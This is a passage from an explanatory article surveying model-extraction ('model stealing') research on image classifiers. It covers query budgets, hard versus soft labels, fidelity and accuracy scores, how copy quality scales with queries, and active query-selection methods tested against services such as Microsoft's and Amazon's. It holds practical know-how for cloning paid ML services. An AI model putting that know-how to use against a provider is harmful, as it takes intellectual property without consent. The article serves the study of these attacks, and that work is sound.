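# Model extraction: how the number of queries, the mix of query sources and the length of training affect the copy

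## What model extraction is and how a copy is scored

Model extraction, which many papers call model stealing, means training a copy of a machine-learning model on the model's answers to queries. Whoever makes the copy needs only an interface that accepts inputs and returns predictions, not the model's weights or training data. Companies sell access to such interfaces by the query.

Suppose a company offers an image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes. An attacker sends it 1,000 photographs, gets a label for each, and trains a second classifier on the photograph-label pairs, much as one would train on human-labelled photographs. The company's classifier is the victim (also called the target or oracle), and the attacker's is the surrogate (also called the substitute, clone, thief or student). The pairs are the transfer set.

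This line of research largely starts with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), although Lowd and Meek had earlier shown how to recover a linear classifier from its labels. Tramèr and colleagues studied cloud services that let customers train a model and charge others for its predictions. Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so the attack above would have cost fifty cents. The researchers copied models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's services, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

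Those attacks worked by solving for the victim's parameters. A logistic regression with d input features has d + 1 unknown parameters. Each answer that includes a probability gives one linear equation in them, so d + 1 independent queries determine the model exactly. The two-class models in the experiments took 41 queries on average. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) later recovered the weights of neural networks with one hidden layer. Solving for parameters requires a victim of simple, known form, and the most efficient methods also require precise numerical outputs. Training a surrogate requires neither, but it yields an approximation and usually takes more queries. When Tramèr and colleagues assumed a service that returned only labels, their attacks still produced copies that matched the victim on over 99% of inputs,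 but used up to 100 times as many queries. The query count for one family of attacks therefore can't be used to estimate the count for the other.

### Queries, answers and training steps

The query budget, B, is the total number of inputs that the attacker may send. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues point out in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, that many papers confuse the budget with the number of queries an attack needs. The budget is an external limit, which price, rate limits or monitoring may impose. An attack with a budget of 50,000 queries may have stopped improving after 20,000, and the reader often cannot tell. Inputs that the attacker sends only to check the surrogate's progress should also count towards the budget.

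A raw query count also doesn't show how hard the task is. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, therefore report a query score, which is the query budget divided by the number of examples the victim was trained on. They use CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. If the victim was trained on all 50,000, the 1,000 queries in the example give a query score of 0.02. The published attacks they tabulate have scores from 0.02 to 600. An outsider may not know the size of a commercial service's training set, and then cannot compute the score.

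The victim may answer with a hard label, its top answer alone, or with a soft label, its probabilities over all answers. For one photograph the hard label might be "cat" and the soft label cat 0.70, dog 0.28, bird 0.02. The difference enters through the quantity that training tries to lower, usually the cross-entropy between the victim's answer p and the surrogate's probabilities q:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

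Here k runs over the classes. With a hard label, p is 1 for cat and 0 for everything else, so only the cat term remains, and training raises the surrogate's probability for cat. With a soft label, every class contributes, so the surrogate also learns that dog was a fairly close second. In the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, every paper that compared the two kinds of label got better surrogates from soft ones. In one result from the survey, Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 unrelated images to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.6% accuracy. Their surrogate reached 88.2% with soft labels and 53.6% with hard ones.

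An epoch is one pass of training over the whole transfer set. The training program splits the pairs into small batches and takes one optimisation step per batch, averaging the gradient of the loss over the batch and moving the weights slightly against it. With 1,000 pairs and batches of 50, an epoch has 20 steps, and 100 epochs have 2,000. With ten times as many queries, 100 epochs have 20,000 steps, so two surrogates with equal epoch counts may have had very different amounts of training.

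### Where the queries come from

In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues sort query data into four kinds. Original data comes from the same distribution as the victim's training data. Problem-domain data fits the same task but comes from elsewhere, such as other people's photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Non-problem-domain data is unrelated to the task, such as holiday pictures for a classifier of chest X-rays. The fourth kind is data the attacker generates in data-free extraction, where they have no real inputs. Original data is in-distribution, and the other three kinds are out-of-distribution, whether or not they are related to the task. An attacker may take all the queries from one dataset (single-source sampling) or divide them among several (mixed-source sampling). They may pick inputs at random or by active selection, which means choosing the next queries based on what the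 current surrogate has not yet learned.

The kinds of query data can overlap. If a researcher trains the victim on half of a dataset and queries it with the other half, the review counts the queries as original data, though the victim has never seen them. Some supposedly unrelated datasets share classes or even images with the victim's own. The term "data-free" is even looser, since the generator may have learned from real pictures. For example, Oliynyk and colleagues made their artificial images with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on real pictures. It is therefore worth checking a label such as "data-free" against the paper's method section.

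### Accuracy, fidelity and joint accuracy

Take N test inputs. Write xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for its true label, v for the victim and s for the surrogate, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Then:

- accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) = yᵢ]
- fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) = v(xᵢ)]
- joint accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[v(xᵢ) = s(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's answer, mistakes included. Joint accuracy, which Oliynyk and colleagues introduced, is the share on which both models are right. Ten made-up test inputs show how the three come apart:

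| Input | True label | Victim | Surrogate | Surrogate correct | Agrees with victim | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | dog | dog | dog | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | bird | bird | bird | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | bird | bird | bird | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | cat | cat | dog | no | no | no |
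| 8 | dog | cat | cat | no | yes | no |
| 9 | bird | dog | dog | no | yes | no |
| 10 | dog | bird | dog | yes | no | no |
| Total | | | | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The surrogate's accuracy is 70%, its fidelity 80% and its joint accuracy 60%. The victim's accuracy is also 70%, but the two models disagree on inputs 7 and 10, so equal accuracy doesn't mean the surrogate is a perfect copy. Fidelity minus joint accuracy is the share of inputs on which both models make the same mistake (inputs 8 and 9), and the surrogate's accuracy minus joint accuracy is the share on which it is right and the victim is wrong (input 10).

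Real surrogates show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In one experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues, the victim was a ResNet-34, a standard image network, with 93.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The surrogate had the same architecture and learned from 45,000 original images with hard labels. It reached 96.67% accuracy, 93.50% fidelity and 92.15% joint accuracy. The surrogate was three points more accurate than the victim but disagreed with it on 6.5% of the test images. It repeated the victim's mistake on 1.35% of the test images, and on 4.52% it was right where the victim was wrong. Much of its advantage in accuracy probably arose because it started from weights trained on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, whereas this victim did not. For the two other victims in the same comparison, the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity were within half a point of each other. The victim's accuracy also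 tends to limit how high fidelity can go.

Terms in older papers can be misleading. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, use "extraction accuracy" to mean agreement with the victim, or fidelity. They also noted that a copy may predict true labels better than its victim does and still match the victim poorly.

### Why an attacker would want one or the other

Jagielski and colleagues tie the choice of score to the attacker's motive. A thief wants a usable product without paying for the data and training behind it, so the score that matters is accuracy. Copying the victim's errors would only make the product worse. An attacker with the other motive, which they call reconnaissance, wants a surrogate to study before attacking the victim itself. The surrogate can be used to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err, or for membership inference, which means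 working out whether a given record was in the training data. Both work better the more closely the surrogate matches the victim, including its errors, so the score that matters is fidelity.

The two goals conflict only on inputs the victim gets wrong, where a surrogate can give the true answer or the victim's answer but not both. Functional equivalence is stricter than fidelity because it requires the surrogate to agree with the victim on every possible input, not only on inputs like those in the test set. Queries alone cannot recover the victim's exact weights, because many different settings of the weights produce identical behaviour.

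Their largest experiment is an example of theft, and it also shows how a high score can mislead. The victim was trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker had the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and used the victim to label them. The best test of such a theft is whether the surrogate beats a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, without any queries. The surrogate did so modestly. On a lenient score that considers each model's top five answers, accuracy rose from 93.70% to 94.26% and fidelity from 95.11% to 96.24%. The model trained without queries already had a fidelity of 95% because two models that are good at the same task agree on most inputs. A surrogate's score therefore means little without this baseline, especially when the attacker has good labelled data of their own.

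### Copies with the same fidelity

Even a fair fidelity score doesn't fully describe a copy. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) examined how much surrogates of similar fidelity differ from one another. They trained one victim per dataset and ran two standard extraction attacks against it. They then generated thousands of variants of each surrogate using dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of the network while it makes predictions. They used ten dropout rates from 1% to 10%, with 5,000 variants at each rate in the image and tabular tasks.

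The two most important measures are ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with the reference surrogate, and discrepancy, the largest share on which any single variant disagrees with it. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, fidelity to the victim stayed near 0.96 at every dropout rate, while ambiguity rose from about 0.30 to above 0.70. At the upper end of that range, at least one equally faithful variant gave a different diagnosis from the reference surrogate for most of the X-rays. When the surrogates predicted income from census data, the gaps between demographic groups also varied from one variant to another, so a surrogate could match the victim well overall and still distribute its errors differently.

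Discrepancy is a better guide than ambiguity to how much one copy may differ from another. On the X-rays it stayed below 0.0435, so no single variant differed from the reference on more than about one image in 23. Ambiguity pools the disagreements of 5,000 variants, so it can reach 100% even when each variant flips only a few inputs. In one of the census tasks, ambiguity went as high as 1.00 with discrepancy close to zero. The variants are perturbations of one surrogate, not separate extractions. Baltz and colleagues think this makes their estimates conservative, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

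An older experiment tests this more directly. Jagielski and colleagues trained ten surrogates to recognise clothing, using the same transfer set and varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The surrogates agreed with one another on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of random inputs. The warning against one-number scores therefore holds without dropout too, and a fidelity figure applies only to the kind of inputs used to measure it. Agreement of 93% on ordinary images gives little assurance to an attacker who wants to use the surrogate to craft adversarial examples.

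### Comparing published attacks

Few papers allow a direct comparison of how good a copy a given budget produces. The review by Oliynyk and colleagues classifies its 47 papers by what the attacker knows: four kinds of query data, three kinds of output (labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients), and whether the surrogate shares the victim's architecture. That makes 24 combinations, and only attacks within the same combination face the same difficulty. No combination has more than 11 papers, and a quarter have none.

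Papers on attacks within one combination may still report different kinds of score, and no score appears in all 47 papers. *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, tabulates an overlapping set of 44 papers, of which 26 give only accuracy, 6 only fidelity and 12 both. A surrogate's accuracy means little unless the paper also gives the victim's. In the same tables, one data-free attack with hard labels reached 78.72% accuracy with 20 million queries, and another reached 73.81% with 17.6 million. The first attack's victim had 95.5% accuracy and the second's had 82.5%, so the first surrogate reached 82% of its victim's accuracy and the second 89%. The published figures do not settle which attack is stronger.

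Some papers report a third score, transferability, which is how often adversarial examples made for the surrogate also fool the victim. It would suit the reconnaissance motive well, but it depends heavily on how much the inputs may be altered. In the 12 papers whose settings the review lists, the maximum alteration ranges from 0.01 to 0.9.

Pre-training is perhaps the worst gap in reporting, given how much it can help a surrogate. Only 18 of the 47 papers state whether the surrogate started from pre-trained weights, and only 7 state it for the victim. The tasks are also narrow, with 45 of the 47 papers using CIFAR-10 or one of two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and the other of clothing. The query budgets don't closely match real access either. Most experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries. In a survey of deployed models that Oliynyk and colleagues cite,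 outsiders most often could not query the model at all. Unlimited access was the second most common case, and some models allowed fewer than 100 queries.

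## How quality rises with the number of queries

To measure the effect of extra queries, a study has to vary their number and keep the rest of the attack the same. Oliynyk and colleagues did this in *Attackers Can Do Better*, where they trained three victim models on CIFAR-10, all of which returned only hard labels. The smallest, SimpleNet, has about 5 million weights and reached 91.76% accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34s with about 21 million weights each. One started from random weights and reached 93.61%, and the other started from ImageNet weights and reached 97.14%.

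The researchers ran 180 attack configurations against each victim, one for every combination of three surrogate architectures, three sources of queries, five budgets and four ways of picking or altering the queries. The budgets ranged from 1,000 to 45,000 queries, or query scores of 0.02 to 0.9. The queries came from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10 (another collection of small photographs in the same ten classes) or from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers scored every surrogate on CIFAR-10's test images, whatever the source of its queries.

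### Fidelity at five budgets

One of the surrogates was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-34, which started from ImageNet weights. With randomly picked queries, its fidelity to the pre-trained ResNet-34 victim was as follows:

| Queries | Original images (CIFAR-10) | Related images (CINIC-10) | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.68% | 73.41% | 67.10% |
| 5,000 | 88.94% | 84.06% | 72.14% |
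| 10,000 | 92.31% | 86.38% | 70.63% |
| 20,000 | 94.13% | 89.12% | 69.16% |
| 45,000 | 95.44% | 91.76% | 74.00% |

The gain from additional queries shrinks quickly. With original images, going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries adds 6.3 points of fidelity, while going from 20,000 to 45,000 adds 1.3. The source of the images matters at least as much as their number. An attacker with 10,000 original images got a better copy than one with 45,000 CINIC-10 images, and 1,000 CINIC-10 images produced nearly as good a copy as 45,000 generated ones.

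With generated images, fidelity fell by three points between 5,000 and 20,000 queries. The published figures have no error bars, so this may be noise between training runs. The drop is also partly specific to this victim. With generated images, the same surrogate's fidelity rose from 65.86% to 78.78% against SimpleNet and from 66.32% to 77.28% against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, without a dip in either case.

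The choice of surrogate can matter more than a tenfold difference in the number of queries. With 1,000 original images, a SimpleNet with random starting weights reached 48.16% fidelity to the pre-trained victim. It needed between 10,000 and 20,000 queries to match what the ResNet-18 reached with 1,000. The two surrogates differ in both architecture and pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Of the two pre-trained surrogates, the ResNet-18 did better than the larger ResNet-34 against all three victims with 1,000 original images, but the ResNet-34 did better against all three with 45,000.

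### How many queries halve the disagreement

Oliynyk and colleagues did not fit a formula to their results. The exponents below are rough estimates calculated from the published fidelities, and they are useful mainly for comparing the three columns.

Let D be the disagreement, which is 100% minus fidelity, and suppose that it falls as a power of the query budget B:

D = c · B⁻ᵃ

A larger exponent a means that extra queries pay off faster. Two measurements are enough to solve for it, because the constant c cancels:

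a = ln(D₁/D₂) / ln(B₂/B₁)

With original images, D falls from 17.32% at 1,000 queries to 4.56% at 45,000. That gives a = ln(17.32/4.56) / ln(45) = 1.33/3.81, or about 0.35. To halve D, the attacker needs 2^(1/a) times as many queries, or about 7 times as many.

| Source of queries | D at 1,000 | D at 45,000 | a | Budget multiplier that halves D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 17.32% | 4.56% | 0.35 | about 7 |
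| CINIC-10 | 26.59% | 8.24% | 0.31 | 9 to 10 |
| Generated images | 32.90% | 26.00% | 0.06 | over 70,000 |

The last multiplier has no practical meaning, except that an attacker can't expect to halve the disagreement by sending more images of this kind.

The calculation used only the two end points, so the three budgets in between can test it:

| Source of queries | 5,000: predicted / measured | 10,000: predicted / measured | 20,000: predicted / measured |
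|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 90.1% / 88.9% | 92.3% / 92.3% | 93.9% / 94.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 83.8% / 84.1% | 86.9% / 86.4% | 89.4% / 89.1% |
| Generated images | 70.2% / 72.1% | 71.5% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 69.2% |

The formula's predictions for the photographs are decent, off by at most 1.2 points. It fails for the generated images because it can't produce a curve that falls and then rises again.

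Even the decent fit does not establish a general law. Some curve of this form passes through any two points, and the points between them test it only within that range. The exponent a for original images varies from 0.28 to 0.52 between neighbouring budgets, and it also depends on the models. With a ResNet-34 surrogate instead of a ResNet-18, a rises to 0.46, and halving the disagreement takes about 4.5 times the queries. When the ResNet-18 copies SimpleNet instead of the pre-trained ResNet-34, a is 0.21 overall and only 0.08 between 20,000 and 45,000 queries, where the curve has nearly stopped rising.

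Extrapolating from this formula is even riskier. By the formula, halving the 4.56% disagreement again would take about 325,000 original images, but CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000. The predicted fidelity of 97.7% would also be above the victim's own accuracy, and the next part explains why fidelity that high is hard to reach.

The curve can be much flatter for commercial services. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) copied Microsoft's service for recognising facial expressions, using randomly chosen photographs of faces. The service returned confidence scores, which are soft labels. Fidelity was 68.94% with 256 queries and 83.29% with 8,192, and the spread between runs was less than half a point in both cases. From 1,024 queries on, each doubling added about two points. The same calculation gives a = 0.18, so halving the disagreement would take nearly 50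 times as many queries. Applying the CIFAR-10 exponent to this service would have greatly overestimated the benefit of more queries.

### Why the curves flatten

Part of the reason is that random queries become redundant as the surrogate improves. With 10,000 original images, the ResNet-18 already agreed with the pre-trained victim on 92.31% of test images. At that rate, the two models would disagree on only about 77 of the next 1,000 random images from the same distribution. The other 923 may still refine the surrogate's probabilities, but they would not correct its predicted labels.

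The victim's own accuracy also limits fidelity. Write A for the victim's accuracy, r for the share of its correct answers that the surrogate reproduces, and w for the share of its mistakes that the surrogate reproduces. Then:

fidelity = A · r + (1 − A) · w

Oliynyk and colleagues measured how often surrogates reproduced the victim's correct answers and its mistakes. Each surrogate had the same architecture as its victim and was trained on 45,000 original images. The surrogate of the pre-trained ResNet-34 reproduced 98.18% of the victim's correct answers and 51.40% of its mistakes. The victim was correct 97.14% of the time, so the surrogate's fidelity was 0.9714 × 0.9818 + 0.0286 × 0.5140, or 96.84%. The two shares were 94.83% and 43.57% for SimpleNet, and 98.44% and 21.13% for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

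If a surrogate reproduced every correct answer and none of the mistakes, its fidelity would equal A, the victim's accuracy. To exceed A, it must gain more from copying mistakes than it loses on correct answers, which is difficult when it learns mistakes so much less well. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits the surrogate's fidelity and that better victims are easier to copy faithfully.

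The victim's accuracy is only a soft limit on fidelity. In their results, a ResNet-34 surrogate of SimpleNet reached 91.95% fidelity, slightly above SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. It lost 1.41 points by disagreeing with the victim's correct answers and gained 1.60 by matching its mistakes. The claim that better victims are easier to copy also has exceptions. After 45,000 original images, a SimpleNet surrogate with random starting weights reached 91.41% fidelity to a ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch, but 90.33% to the more accurate pre-trained one. With generated images, the gap was 17 points in the same direction. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in training, since a surrogate without pre-training is worse at capturing a pre-trained victim's mistakes. Three victims are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of their other differences.

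The low share of copied mistakes may partly reflect the choice of queries. The original images came from CIFAR-10's training set, which the victims had almost certainly been trained on. A network makes few mistakes on its own training images, so the transfer set would have held few mistakes to learn from. The published figures are consistent with this explanation. After 45,000 CINIC-10 images, the ResNet-34 surrogate reproduced 42% of the mistakes made by the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch, twice the share it reproduced after as many original images. But the CINIC-10 surrogate was also less accurate (90.15% against 96.67%), and a weaker model tends to share more mistakes with any other model. A proper test would need original images that the victim had never seen.

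Randomness in training also limits fidelity. The ten surrogates that Jagielski and colleagues trained on the same answers agreed on only 93.4% of ordinary test images. Wherever two surrogates disagree, at least one of them differs from the victim. A pair that disagrees on 6.6% of images must therefore differ from the victim on at least 3.3% on average, which caps the pair's average fidelity at 96.7%. More queries might make the surrogates agree more often, but when the transfer set is fixed, chance alone determines which copy is closer to the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that this randomness mainly affects agreement on inputs the victim gets wrong, which fits the low shares above.

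### What learning theory guarantees

In active learning, a branch of machine learning that long predates these attacks, a learner chooses which inputs someone should label, to need as few labels as possible. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that an attacker is in the same position, with the victim supplying the labels. They concentrated on query synthesis, in which the learner can make up any input instead of choosing from a fixed pool.

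Let q(ε, δ) be the number of queries a learner uses to reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This number depends on the class of models the learner has to identify, such as linear classifiers or decision trees of a given size. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that if a query-synthesis learner exists for a class, an attacker can run it and send its queries to the victim. This extracts any victim in that class to within ε, with the same number of queries and the same confidence. For one class of decision trees, an existing learner uses a number of queries that is polynomial in 1/ε and in the two numbers that describe the size of the class.

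In a textbook example, the victim takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is above a hidden threshold. An attacker who queries the midpoint, and then the midpoint of whichever half still contains the threshold, halves the uncertainty with each query and needs seven queries to locate the threshold to within 0.01. An attacker who sends random numbers needs about 300 to get that close with 95% confidence. The error falls exponentially with chosen queries, but only roughly as 1/B (an exponent of 1) with random ones, where B is the number of queries.

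The CIFAR-10 results don't come near either rate, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to. It converts a learner's query count into an attacker's, so it is only as useful as the learner's count, and theorists have no tight count for a network with 21 million weights. The bound also has to hold for the hardest victim in the class, and an attacker's particular victim may be easier to copy. The theorem applies only if the victim belongs to the class for which the learner works, and a ResNet-18 that copies a ResNet-34 may not be able to match it exactly, however many answers it gets. Nor does q(ε, δ) account for starting from ImageNet weights, which probably saved thousands of queries in these experiments. Finally, the guarantee covers error on one distribution of inputs, but an attacker who uses CINIC-10 or generated images trains on one distribution and is scored on another.

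If extraction is a form of active learning, an attack that needs very few queries should also work well as an active-learning method. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) notes that the active-learning literature reports less impressive results than extraction papers, some of which claim success with one or two thousand queries. It attributes much of this apparent success to the data the attacker already has, and recommends testing attackers who have only 0 to 5% of the data.

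The CIFAR-10 curves are open to the same objection. The pre-trained victim gives the true label for 97% of test images and probably for a larger share of its training images, so an attacker who sends it original photographs gets back nearly the same labels a careful human would give. The first column of fidelities is therefore close to the learning curve of a ResNet-18 on labelled photographs, and the victim saves the attacker the work of labelling them. Oliynyk and colleagues did not report a surrogate trained on the true labels, so the published results don't show what fidelity the attacker would have reached without the victim.

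### Choosing queries by rule

Most random queries improve the surrogate little, so an attacker may do better by choosing queries deliberately. The ideal query is one that the victim and surrogate would answer differently, but the attacker cannot know the victim's answer before sending the query. Active selection methods therefore rank candidate queries by a substitute that the attacker can compute without querying the victim, usually a measure of the surrogate's uncertainty.

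Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, an attack of their own design, compare it with several standard rules. Three of these use only the surrogate's probabilities for each candidate. Least confidence takes 1 minus the highest probability and prefers large values. Margin takes the gap between the two highest probabilities and prefers small values. Entropy is −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ, where qₖ is the surrogate's probability for class k. It is largest when the surrogate spreads its probability evenly, and the rule prefers large values. Three made-up candidates show that the rules can disagree:

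| Candidate | Surrogate's probabilities (cat, dog, bird) | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

The margin rule picks candidate 2, for which the surrogate gives cat and dog nearly equal probabilities. The other two rules pick candidate 3, for which the surrogate spreads probability fairly evenly across the classes. All three rules rank candidate 1 last.

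If an attacker selects queries by uncertainty alone, the most uncertain candidates may be near-copies of one another, so the attacker uses several queries to get the same information. The k-centre rule addresses this by picking spread-out candidates, so that every image left in the pool lies close to some picked image, with distance measured in the surrogate's internal representation.

Marich combines uncertainty and spread with a third idea. The attacker first sends some random queries and trains a surrogate on the answers. Each later round then has three steps:

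1. Compute the surrogate's entropy for every image still in the pool, and keep the images with the highest values.
2. For each of these, compute how the entropy would change if the image changed slightly. Group the images by these gradients into as many clusters as there are classes, and keep the images closest to the cluster centres. This makes the selection more varied.
3. Among the queries already answered, find those on which the surrogate's prediction differs most from the victim's answer. Keep the candidates that most resemble them.

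The attacker sends the remaining images to the victim, adds the answers to the transfer set and trains the surrogate further. If the first step keeps 1,000 images and each of the next two keeps half, a round uses 250 queries. With 500 random queries at the start and ten rounds, the total is 3,000. The victim's answers to new candidates are unknown, so the third step infers where the two models will disagree from where they already have. Karmakar and Basu derive the entropy and mismatch steps from a single objective, which rewards an informative surrogate that matches the victim. They add the clustering step to save queries.

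*Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues) replaces the single surrogate with five networks of different sizes and ranks candidates by how much the five disagree. In one version, each network votes for a label, and the score is the entropy of the votes. The score is 0 if all five vote "ship" and about 0.50 if one votes "truck" instead. In the other version, the score is the entropy of the average of the five sets of probabilities. Either way, a candidate scores high because it is hard for several models, so the score should depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

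Oliynyk and colleagues adapted their rule from ActiveThief, an earlier attack by Pal and colleagues. In each round, it first finds the candidates nearest the surrogate's decision boundary, those whose predicted class would flip after the smallest change, then chooses half of them with the k-centre rule. After every round, the surrogate trains from scratch on all the answers collected so far.

### What active selection gains

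The results of Oliynyk and colleagues look encouraging at first. They report active selection in detail for the ResNet-18 surrogate with generated images, where the attacker needs help most. Compared with the same number of random queries, fidelity changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Queries | SimpleNet victim | ResNet-34 victim, from scratch | ResNet-34 victim, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
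| 1,000 | −1.77 | +1.92 | +1.08 |
| 5,000 | −0.16 | +3.14 | −2.15 |
| 10,000 | +3.28 | +5.15 | +4.98 |
| 20,000 | +1.23 | +2.60 | +4.46 |

At 10,000 queries the gain is 3 to 5 points for every victim. At 1,000 and 5,000 it is unreliable, and is negative in three of six comparisons. Oliynyk and colleagues think the first surrogate, trained on a small random sample, is too poor to rank candidates. Jindal and colleagues make the same point about earlier attacks that rely on a single surrogate, and they use five networks to try to fix this. The explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it directly, for example by letting a well-trained surrogate choose the first 1,000 queries for a new one.

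The gain from active selection also has to shrink at large budgets. The pool held 45,000 images, so an attacker with 45,000 queries sends all of them and has no selection to make. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend active selection for mid-range budgets from 10,000 queries, and what counts as mid-range depends on the size of this pool. With a pool of a million images, selection could in principle keep helping at much larger budgets.

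For both ResNet-34 victims, 10,000 selected images gave a more faithful copy than all 45,000 did. For the pre-trained victim, 10,000 selected images also beat 20,000 selected ones (75.61% versus 73.62%). Perhaps many of the generated images make the copy worse, and selection leaves them out. But the runs weren't repeated, so chance variation of a couple of points could explain these results equally well, and it would also affect the table of gains.

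The gains were smaller with photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues list results for optimised attacks that used a ResNet-18 to copy a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. At budgets of up to 20,000 queries, fidelity was higher than in their random-query results for the same models by 0.5 to 1.7 points with original images and 0.5 to 1.3 points with CINIC-10. Even these figures may overstate the benefit of selecting queries, because the researchers also tried altering images to lie near the decision boundary, and the list appears to give the result of whichever method did best.

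Marich's results show how much the gain depends on the surrogate. In the experiment closest to the ones above, the victim was a ResNet with 91.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacker had 8,429 hard-label queries drawn from ImageNet. Karmakar and Basu trained two surrogates, a plain convolutional network and a pre-trained ResNet-18, and report their accuracy:

| Surrogate | Random queries | Best rival rule | Marich |
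|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 40.66 ± 2.58% | 42.05 ± 1.38% | 56.11 ± 1.34% |
| Pre-trained ResNet-18 | 70.49 ± 2.02% | 70.67 ± 0.12% | 71.65 ± 0.88% |

Marich added 15 points for the plain network. For the pre-trained one it added about one point, which is within the spread of the random runs. Switching to the pre-trained surrogate while keeping random queries added 30 points. An attacker who could get free pre-trained weights would use those first, and would then gain little from choosing queries carefully. Marich also did well with very simple models. Against a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits, it reached 73.98% accuracy with 1,863 images of handwritten letters, while random selection reached 46.91%. Both figures varied by about six points between runs.

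The main result of Army of Thieves is harder to interpret because the attack changes more than the rule for selecting queries. The victim was a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker had 30,000 queries to choose from 1.2 million ImageNet images. A single ResNet-34 surrogate reached 76.88% fidelity with random queries, 75.26% with ActiveThief's entropy rule and 75.71% with its k-centre rule. The five-network attack reached 83.82%, but it also answers by majority vote among its networks, and one of them, a more modern EfficientNet, reached 87.12% on its own. Jindal and colleagues list no five-network attack with random queries, which would isolate the effect of the selection rule.

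Their results allow a partial check, because one of the five networks was a ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10 its best fidelity was 75.33%, slightly below that of the single ResNet-34 with random queries. On the paper's three other image datasets, its fidelity was 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than with random queries. So with the same architecture, selecting queries by disagreement helped a little or not at all, and most of the reported gain came from using more and better networks.

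The least favourable results come from commercial services. Liang and colleagues tested the k-centre rule on facial-expression services from Microsoft and Amazon, with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 queries and error bars on each result. The rule did worse than random queries in 11 of 15 comparisons, though often by less than the spread between runs. On one collection of faces it did worse at every budget. Its largest gain was 0.8 points, at 8,192 queries to Microsoft's service. They too blame the early surrogate, because much of the budget is gone before it can rank faces sensibly, and they advise against active learning for attacks on real services. They also cite ActiveThief's results on CIFAR-10, where the k-centre rule gained about one point on average but lost 0.6 points at 25,000 queries.

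A better selection rule may still exist, but the random-query curve is a reasonable starting point for estimating how good a copy a given number of queries can produce. When the surrogate is pre-trained and the images are real, it is reasonable to add a point or two for query selection. If a paper claims a larger gain, it is worth checking whether its random baseline used the same surrogate.

At small budgets, the images that the attacker doesn't send may help more than a rule for selecting which ones to send. In semi-supervised learning, the surrogate trains on both the answered queries and the unanswered images, which it labels provisionally itself. When Liang and colleagues tried this against Amazon's service, fidelity rose from 41.41% to 49.73% with 256 queries and from 59.66% to 62.32% with 2,048. The gain was larger at the smaller budget, where active selection is least reliable. Against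 Microsoft's service, the method added only about one point on average. The Amazon surrogate also matched the service slightly less well on adversarial examples than it did without the unanswered images, which would matter to an attacker whose motive is reconnaissance.

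## Drawing queries from one source or several

Attackers rarely have many images like those the victim model was trained on, but they can download almost any number of other images. When the similar images run out, attackers can stop querying or use the rest of their query budget on other images. Even an attacker with plenty of similar images might mix in others in the hope that variety improves the copy.

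An attacker with a fixed budget of B queries draws a share w of them from the best available source, meaning the one closest to the inputs used to score the surrogate. The remaining share, 1 − w, is filler from other sources. If the attacker has only n images from the best source, w cannot exceed n/B. With 500 such images and a budget of 50,000 queries, w is at most 1%.

### Separating the effects of mixing

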